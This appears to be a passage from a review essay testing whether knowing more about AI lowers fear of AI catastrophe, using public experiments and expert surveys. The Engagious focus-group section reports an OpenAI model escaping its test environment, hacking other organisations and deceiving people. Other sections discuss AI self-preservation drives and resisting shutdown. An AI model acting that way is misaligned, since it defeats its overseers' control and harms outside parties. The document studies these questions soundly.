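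Some of Haslberger's participants may have agreed in July 2023 that AI was a serious threat because they thought ChatGPT itself was sinister. Those people had good reason to reconsider after it helped them fix an email. Others may have been thinking of engineered pandemics or of future systems that nobody can switch off, and half an hour with ChatGPT gave them almost no relevant evidence. Nobody asked participants what threat they had in mind, so we can't tell how many in each group changed their answers. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) adds that the results reflect a time when such tools were new and few workplaces depended on them.

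A better experiment would ask people separately how worried they feel and how likely they think particular catastrophes are, both before they start using AI and several months later. Getting used to AI should mainly reduce their worry, while correcting a mistaken belief should also lower their estimates of likelihood, but only for the dangers that belief concerned.

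## Experiments that present information or arguments about AI risk

People learn little about catastrophes from half an hour with a chatbot, but an article or a lecture can address the subject directly. Experiments with such material are a closer test of the deficit model's second prediction, that people worry less as they learn more. However, many of these experiments use warnings, which usually alarm people.

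### Headlines about the end of humanity

Some critics of the AI industry argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harm that AI already does, such as biased screening of job applicants. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. One group saw five news headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence, each with a few lines of text. Other groups saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded.

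The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
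| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 points is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale. The effect is fairly small, but it came from reading just five more headlines after more than a year of news about ChatGPT.

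It is less clear what the headlines changed, because the capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't has no obvious way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But the effect they report on catastrophic risk was measured with the capability question, so it doesn't show that readers came to think a catastrophe was more likely.

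The results for present harms mostly count against the distraction theory. The one exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Separate ratings can't fully test the theory, because a person can rate two problems 8 out of 10 and still spend all her time on one of them.

People rated AI as less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and rated a catastrophe as less likely, regardless of what they had read. They expected both to have about equally large impacts. The University of Zurich's press summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, omits the finding about impact. People seem to worry more about losing their jobs than about extinction because they think job loss is more likely, not because they think extinction would matter less.

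### An evening at Harvard

A lecture can present the arguments in much more depth than a headline. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superhuman AI. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and 13 minutes answering the audience. One of Kestin's objections was that chatbots learn from human writing, so they may be better able to interpret human values than earlier kinds of AI.

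In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard or read about the arguments.

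| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The bottom row shows very little, because two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates by about 20 points each and the other eight didn't move. The pattern in the other rows is stronger, and it makes sense that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before.

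If hearing the arguments raises people's estimates by about ten points, and the increase lasts, then people who had heard them before should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. But prior exposure had no significant correlation with estimates before the talk. The increase may fade, or people who read widely about AI may also encounter good counterarguments. The sample may also have been too small to detect a difference. If estimates typically differed from the average by 30 points, chance alone would often produce gaps of about nine points between the 15 people in the first row and the 42 in the last two.

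The most likely reason is that the audience chose to attend. People who had barely heard of the arguments and found them silly would probably not spend an evening at a talk with that title. The newcomers who did come may have been more worried than most newcomers, which would hide any link between exposure and worry. Field's survey did find such a link.

The event had no control group, but it almost certainly changed people's answers, since 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them. A control group could show why. Suppose a similar audience heard an equally assured speaker say that AI was safe, and newcomers' estimates fell by 12 points. The pattern in the table would then show that newcomers are easy to persuade, and little about whether Soares's arguments are good.

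Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he had a strong interest in persuading the audience, and he also co-wrote the study that measured whether he succeeded. The poll was anonymous and the analysis is simple, which leaves little room for bias in the numbers but more in their interpretation. Kestin and Soares suggest that people were updating their beliefs. Part of their evidence is that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, but a charismatic speaker could have the same effect with bad arguments.

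A less obvious weakness is that the survey asked about prior exposure only after the event. Attendees who found the talk surprising might have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand, and those whose minds it didn't change might have decided that they had known "a great deal". This effect alone could produce some of the pattern.

Better-controlled experiments on other subjects suggest that a wish to please the researchers isn't the whole explanation. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend about six minutes writing a story, with an AI system's help, about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. Among people who knew little about the subject, those who wrote a story supported science funding 0.32 standard deviations more than those who read a ready-made story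 about its benefits. Among people who knew more, the difference was close to zero. Because both groups had material that favoured science funding, a wish to please the researchers should have affected both. A second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, had similar but less clear results.

### Warnings compared with neutral information

A defender of the deficit model can reasonably object that a lecture on extinction is advocacy, whether or not its claims are true. A fairer test would give people neutral information about how AI works.

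*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it makes little difference. The study incidentally came close to testing the effect of information about AI risk, because its 815 American participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, read different kinds of article. Some read neutral explainers about large language models, others read neutral explainers about the systems that recommend films and products, and 97 read articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI.

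The people who read about catastrophe lowered their rating of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale and became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Those who read neutral explainers raised their rating by 0.05 to 0.13 points. The deficit model would predict these increases, though they are small.

Hou and colleagues found no clear change in answers about losing control of AI among people who read about catastrophe. However, they had asked different questions before and after. The earlier questions included the mild claim that people may come to rely too much on AI, while the later ones included the claim that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, so it is more useful to compare how far it fell in each.

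| Articles | Change in rating of AI's effect on society | Change in agreement with statements about losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Language models, neutral | +0.13 | −0.35 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral | +0.07 | −0.72 |

All the groups started at about the same level of agreement that humans could lose control. After reading, people given articles about catastrophe agreed about 0.6 points more strongly than those given articles about recommendation systems. But people given neutral articles about language models also agreed almost 0.4 points more strongly than the recommendation-systems group, while becoming slightly more positive about AI's effect on society.

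One of those neutral articles explained that nobody fully understands how large language models work, and another announced a more capable model. Both facts are reasons to doubt that people will stay in control, though neither is a warning, and a reader might learn them from any good introduction to the subject. Some of the difference may be superficial, because one of the later statements was about AI acting in ways that nobody fully understands, and people had just read almost the same thing. Still, this is some evidence that accurate, neutral information can improve people's general opinion of AI and also make them more worried about controlling it.

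News of progress can also make people uneasy. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 Americans read three short news items, one each on language, medicine and romance. About half read items about AI, which covered the models behind ChatGPT, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer, and companion chatbots. The others read about how babies learn language, a possible treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love.

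People trusted the AI developments less than the non-AI ones, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for romance. For language, greater fear explained more of the gap than any other reaction measured. For medicine, the main reason was that people were less excited about AI.

These results don't show that reading about AI reduced anyone's trust in it, because every participant read some news and nobody rated AI beforehand. The gaps also depend on what Nikolova and Angrisani compared AI with. Hardly anyone fears babies learning to talk, and people may distrust a chatbot girlfriend for reasons unrelated to AI in general.

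People's prior awareness of AI or science made no difference to these gaps, whereas prior exposure did at Harvard. But three-quarters of those who read the AI items placed themselves in the bottom two of five levels of awareness, and only ten people chose the top level. The awareness question was also about AI developments in general, not the arguments about extinction, so the two results don't really conflict.

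### Why the content matters more than the amount

The effect of information about AI on people's fear of it depends on which information they get. In the same way, a juror who hears only the prosecution becomes more likely to convict, and one who then hears the defence becomes less likely to, although he learns more about the case each time. It is therefore a mistake to treat knowledge of AI as a single quantity that reduces fear as it grows, as the simplest form of the deficit model does.

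*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal test by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one of eleven short texts and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by 1.3 points. But of 40 people who saw each argument with counterarguments listed beneath it, 21 lowered their estimate and seven raised it.

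The argument that many experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates. Its text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, so reading the 5% figure may have lowered their estimates, as one reader of the results suggested.

Warnings from authority figures also failed to convince conservatives in focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings by the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and liberals found it fairly convincing. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Most participants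 hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

Focus groups are small, Engagious gives no figures for the change, and the second script differed in other ways too. But the difference makes sense. A chief executive who warns about his own product might be sincere or advertising how powerful it is. An actual escape is harder to dismiss, although much more would have to happen for an escape to lead to extinction.

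How AI is presented can affect people's support for it even when they learn no new facts. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read a text that framed AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one that framed it as Pandora's box. Pictures, including ones of menacing robots from films, had no effect.

A message can also change what people believe without moving them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the best. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation, so they had good reason to look for the most effective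 messages. Their result is compatible with the Zurich experiments, because someone can accept that AI might be capable of wiping out humanity and still be much more likely to act on concerns about jobs or children.

### Pleasing the researcher

Campaigners ran the earliest tests of warnings about extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory reports in *Paper Summary* that it showed articles and videos about the danger of AI to 500 Americans and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 it tested seven more items on 350 Americans and found that their estimates rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. The largest increase followed a *Time* article by Yudkowsky that called for shutting down AI development. Concern also rose, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

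Neither test had a control group, and one of the measures used was bound to show some success. It counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction after seeing the item, but as unaffected if they ranked it lower. If an item had no effect, but half of the participants answered a little differently the second time, in random directions, the measure would record increased awareness in a quarter of all participants. The average estimates do not have this flaw, since increases and decreases can cancel out.

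These experiments can also produce demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants. If a researcher asks people how dangerous AI is, shows them a video about its dangers and asks again, most will guess which answer the researcher is hoping for. Some will give it out of politeness, or because repeating their first answer might suggest that they hadn't paid attention. The effect is probably strongest when researchers ask participants whether their views have changed. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants reported that they had become more concerned after about three minutes of reading.

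One of the eleven texts in the AI Impacts test was a dummy, which helps indicate how much such reports are worth. It was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, yet it was among the worst at raising their estimates of risk. Their estimates therefore seem to have been less easily swayed than their opinions of the argument. Demand effects also can't easily explain why 15% of people in the main round *lowered* their estimates after reading an argument for worrying about AI.

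Comparing separate groups, as the Zurich experiments did, reduces the problem because nobody has an earlier answer to revise. But participants who see five headlines in a row about extinction can probably still guess what the researchers are looking for.

### How long a change of mind lasts

Asking participants again after a delay would help to distinguish those who were persuaded from those who were being polite. A person who raised her estimate of the risk to please a researcher has no reason to give the same answer a month later, particularly if a different organisation asks. Persuasion researchers do sometimes follow up with participants later. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment in which people heard arguments for immigration from a human or a chatbot, then answered questions immediately and again five weeks later.

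The experiments on AI risk lack a follow-up to test whether effects last. Hoes and Gilardi report no later measurement, Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only on the night of the event, and the Observatory studied only short-term effects. Field gave AI experts a short reading about catastrophic risk but did not assess whether any change in their opinions lasted.

The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held for its first test, the increase of 6.8 points would shrink to 3.4. But in Noy and Zhang's follow-up, the closest actual measurement on AI, the effects had gone within two weeks. An argument may stay with people longer than a feeling about a tool, or it may fade faster, because someone who attended one lecture doesn't get the constant reminders that come with using a chatbot at work every day.

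If an effect fades, people may have been sincerely persuaded and then forgotten the argument or heard a good reply to it, so the fading wouldn't prove that they were only being polite.

Effects that fade can still add up if people keep seeing warnings. Suppose each article raises a reader's estimate by four points, and half of any accumulated increase disappears within a month. A person who reads one article a month will eventually stay between four and eight points above where she started while she keeps reading. An experiment that tested a single article would measure only a four-point increase, and a follow-up a month later would measure two.

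*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that Americans' awareness of existential risk from AI has climbed again and may be rising about as fast as it did after ChatGPT appeared. The Existential Risk Observatory, which published the report, suspects that the causes are faster progress in AI and incidents with rogue AI systems over the summer, both heavily covered in the media. That is plausible, but surveys like these can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of what people saw AI do firsthand.

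## Surveys of AI experts

If knowing more about AI makes people less worried about it, AI experts should be the least worried. Most comparisons between experts and the public cover the effects of AI in general rather than catastrophe, so their apparent support for this idea may not extend to catastrophic risk.

### The gap between experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared surveys of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 members of the American public, both conducted in the second half of 2024. The experts were authors or speakers at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as research. The table combines their figures with those in Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report.

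| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect a negative effect | 15% | 35% |
| Are very worried about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Are very worried about people getting false information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Think AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| Think this is unlikely | 46% | 18% |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public, but they worried slightly more about false information. 56% of them were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, nearly the same share as among the public.

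Brauner and colleagues asked more specific questions. They had 119 academic experts and 1,100 members of the German public rate how likely various developments were within ten years, then converted the ratings to a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

| Within ten years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | +18 |
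| Criminals misuse AI | +91 | +68 |
| AI improves our health | +69 | +20 |

The experts thought extinction and loss of control much less likely than the public did. However, the public's answers were closer to the middle of the scale on most subjects, good or bad. Someone who has no idea whether AI will destroy humanity may choose an answer near the middle, and so appear to think there is a fair chance of it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than fear.

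Each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 25 experts judged each one. Because of the ten-year limit, an expert who expected a catastrophe in 2045 should have given it the lowest score. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, adds that the team collected the data in early 2023, just after ChatGPT set off a surge of media coverage.

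### Hope for AI and fear of extinction

Optimism about AI's benefits doesn't show what a person thinks about extinction. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 70% chance that AI will make the world much better, a 20% chance that it will change little, and a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. She would probably say yes if asked whether she expects AI to have a positive effect.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. The survey also asked people to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most (68%) thought good outcomes were more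 likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The 5% median is less exact than it looks. Grace's team gave different researchers different versions of the extinction question. One version asked about future AI advances in general, and another asked only about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely than the first, yet its median was 10%. The answers differed only slightly, with 47% of those asked the general question putting the chance at 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked the narrower one. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%.

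In the same survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research, a view similar to the deficit model. They may be right about many of those concerns, but their colleagues' estimates suggest that a person can understand the research and still worry about extinction.

Technical experience also reduced concern less than the deficit model would predict. Seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was. Grace and colleagues compared their respondents with American voters in a 2023 poll. The third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned than the rest, but the researchers were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. The questions were worded differently in the two surveys, so the comparison is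 loose, but it suggests that concern may fall when people first use AI without falling further among those who build it.

### Newer estimates

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses answers from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers to represent human experts. AI has changed a great deal since then, and AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024.

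Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent estimates from a different panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), surveyed in May and June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe in two imagined futures. In one, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and in the other it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

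| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An overall figure depends on how likely each future is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel's average expert had earlier given rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians with averages, a reader of the earlier results disputed how the organisers had summarised them, and experts may have changed their minds about the pace of progress.

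That range includes the 5% median from 2023, but the questions covered different outcomes. The newer survey's definition of catastrophe would include a pandemic that killed a billion people, even if humanity recovered, but not a permanent AI takeover that killed no one.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, compared with 35% for the public. In the Pew survey, by contrast, experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to cause "major harm to humans". But Pew left people to decide what major harm meant, and an expert might not apply the phrase to an accident that kills 50 people. Pew also counted how many people thought harm likely, rather than asking for a probability. Experts may well expect more accidents than the public does while thinking that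 the worst outcomes are less likely.

### Tools and agents

Experts disagree with one another more than they disagree with the public. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Field surveyed 111 experts to try to explain such differences.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Participants rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read a short text and rated the statements again.

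Two of the terms, *scalable oversight* and *instrumental convergence*, are especially relevant. Scalable oversight means methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than humans. For example, a manager who can't find a hidden flaw in a million lines of code might have a second AI system look for it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with different goals can have some of the same sub-goals. A system that runs a warehouse and one that trades stocks would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither can do its job while it is off.

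Of the experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the other experts. Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

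Field argues that experts' beliefs form two clusters. In the "controllable tool" view, future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Experts closer to the first view tended to want very advanced AI sooner.

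Many experts don't fit neatly into either camp. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, since someone can believe that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

The average answers of different professions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), show more clearly where they part ways.

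| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

The professions hardly differed on the first statement, although it is close to the meaning of instrumental convergence. They differed much more on whether people could still turn such a system off, and on how soon the question will arise. An academic might accept that a future system would "want" to stay on but still expect people to be able to turn it off. Learning the term "instrumental convergence" would probably not change that academic's mind.

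### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field suggests that experts may be sceptical about AI risk more because they don't know the literature on it than because they disagree with it. This explanation reverses the deficit model, since it attributes a lack of worry, rather than worry, to knowing too little.

One weakness is that Field measured whether people recognised certain terms, and a person can know an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51% of the experts agreed that advanced systems will develop self-preservation drives, although 63% had little or no familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence". So at least 14% accepted much of the idea without being familiar with the term.

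A few safety researchers may also have produced much of the pattern. Field's averages for them are all consistent with a group of seven people (1.29, for instance, is 9 divided by 7). An average that low means that none of the seven agreed that people can always turn AI off. The 15% agreement among experts who knew scalable oversight fits 3 out of 20 people, and the 41% among those who didn't fits 27 out of 66. If all seven safety researchers were among the 20, then 3 of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. That is lower than 41%, but in groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

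The correlation of −0.23 is fragile in the same way. Its size without the seven safety researchers depends on how they rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence on Field's scale of 0 to 4. A rough calculation puts it close to zero if they averaged 3.5, and at about −0.1 if they averaged 3.

Even a strong correlation between familiarity and concern wouldn't show that reading about AI risk makes experts worry. A graduate student who is already anxious about AI may switch to safety research and learn its vocabulary within months. Another may read two papers, find them unconvincing and go back to computer vision. Ten years later the first will know the terms and the second will have forgotten them, although neither changed their mind. People who can name dozens of homeopathic remedies tend to believe in homeopathy, but that doesn't mean its critics need to read more about it. People who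 know a lot about vaccines also tend to trust them, but what they know is a good reason to do so. The correlation alone can't show which case AI risk resembles.

Field's reading test addresses this more directly, because Field assigned the texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology: an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a much older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth was an ordinary *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

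Participants became very slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the ordinary article. Field concludes that experts' worldviews resist change. This fits poorly with the idea that sceptics are merely uninformed, since uninformed sceptics should have been the easiest to persuade. Some readers disagreed with the text they were given, and one complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph.

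The test was too small to be conclusive, though. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. The Zurich experiments needed thousands of participants to reliably detect the effect of their extinction headlines, and Field's test could easily have missed an effect that small. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, which is a poor substitute for knowing the literature. The Harvard event lasted a whole evening, and newcomers there did raise their estimates, though they had chosen to attend.

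Grace's survey, a much larger test, asked researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that those who had thought about this "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similarly bad, the same as everyone else. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Thinking about a subject isn't the same as reading its literature, and a median can hide differences at the extremes. But if unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, researchers who had barely considered the question should have given clearly lower estimates.

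Grace and colleagues also showed some researchers a summary of an argument from the same Russell essay, that a very capable AI gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. Afterwards, 54% of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Many experts seem to accept the argument when they see it but still not regard the problem as urgent.

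### Who becomes an expert

Selection effects also influence what experts as a group believe. People who are excited about AI are more likely to spend years studying it, and people who think developing it is a mistake will probably choose another career. Experts' calm may therefore come partly from attitudes they held beforehand, like the calm of the people who had already heard of nanotechnology in 2006.

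The shortage of women in the field explains only a little of the gap in optimism between AI experts and the public. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36% of female experts. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, which is still almost three times the 17% among the public.

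The surveys also define "expert" differently, so their results could differ even if each survey were conducted perfectly. Pew's experts included people who study the ethics or business of AI, while Grace's had all published technical research. Brauner's included 11 people who claimed only basic knowledge.

Money and careers could bias experts in either direction. An engineer whose salary and shares depend on an AI company has a motive to believe its products are safe, while a safety researcher's grants depend on other people believing that AI products might be unsafe. In the Pew survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. Working for a company may make people trust the industry, but the gap may also arise because people who distrust the industry prefer to stay at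 a university.

A financial interest in AI doesn't always lead people to play down its dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

Critics have raised the opposite concern, that the AI Impacts survey exaggerates the risks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Only 15% of the people the team contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

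AI Impacts has good answers to much of the concern that people interested in AI risk were more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not extinction. Participants received $50, which gave researchers with no interest in AI risk a reason to reply, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject, so people with a particular interest in it can't have created that result. They could still have raised the mean, which is much more sensitive to a few very high answers.

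### Does building AI help people predict a catastrophe?

An expert's opinion deserves more weight than other people's only if expertise makes it more accurate, as it clearly should for some questions about AI. For example, someone who trains AI models knows more than a layperson about how they fail and how well current safety methods work.

A forecast of catastrophe also depends on non-technical questions. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a 30% chance that such a system would try to, and a 20% chance that governments and companies would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives about 5%. If the last number were 60% instead, the result would be about 14%. Her technical training helps her estimate the first two numbers but is of little use for the third, which depends on politics, business and how people behave under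 pressure.

Researchers' predictions about AI itself are also inconsistent. Grace's team asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. These are nearly the same thing, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The forecast for tasks had also moved 13 years closer since the previous survey, just over a year earlier. The large amount of new evidence from 2023 could justify a big change between surveys, but it can't explain a 69-year gap between two answers from the same survey.

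Experts in other fields have learned from long records of what went wrong, but AI researchers have no past cases of human extinction to learn from. The experts in Slovic's study could base their judgements on yearly deaths, and an aircraft engineer can compare her predictions with decades of crashes and correct her mistakes.

Skilled general forecasters might therefore do better than people who are good at building AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were soon resolved, and that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event. In the 2026 panel, superforecasters thought the smaller disaster at least as likely as experts did, giving it a 70% chance.

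Researchers can score forecasts of near-term events, but they can't score forecasts of extinction in time to be useful. The same panel, for example, estimated a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Once the outcomes of enough such forecasts are known, researchers could check whether the most accurate forecasters, engineers or not, give higher or lower odds of a catastrophe than everyone else.

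## Surveys of values, politics and trust

People's worldviews (their settled values and assumptions about authority, equality, technology and precaution) may influence both whether they use AI and how dangerous they think it is. Someone who believes inventors should be free to experiment will probably try a chatbot early and worry little about AI. Comparing users with non-users who hold similar values should remove the part of the selection effect that comes from worldview.

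### ChatGPT users with the same values

Palm and colleagues made this comparison with 1,330 American adults in May 2024. They asked how concerned people were about eight possible outcomes of AI, such as phone scams, faked election material and robots that become conscious, and averaged the answers. They also asked about use of tools such as ChatGPT and attitudes to science and innovation. All attitude scales had seven points. The table shows how much attitudes to AI differed with each factor among people who were alike in the other three and in sex, race, education, income, party and religiosity.

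| | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI | Belief that benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has used a tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 | +0.86 | +0.65 |
| One point more trust in science to solve problems | −0.17 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| One point more agreement that Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −0.17 | +0.38 | +0.36 |
| One point more agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

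(The first row appears to compare people who had ever used such a tool with people who never had.)

Users were about a quarter of a point less concerned than non-users with the same values, which is roughly the difference between men and women. Values could make a bigger difference. The model predicts a gap of 0.66 points between a user who is neutral about precaution and one who strongly agrees with it.

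ChatGPT use was also linked much more strongly to support for AI than to concern about it. Users were 0.86 points more supportive of developing AI but only 0.26 points less concerned, so they may want more AI while worrying nearly as much as everyone else. Belief in precaution, by contrast, was linked about three times as strongly to concern as to support.

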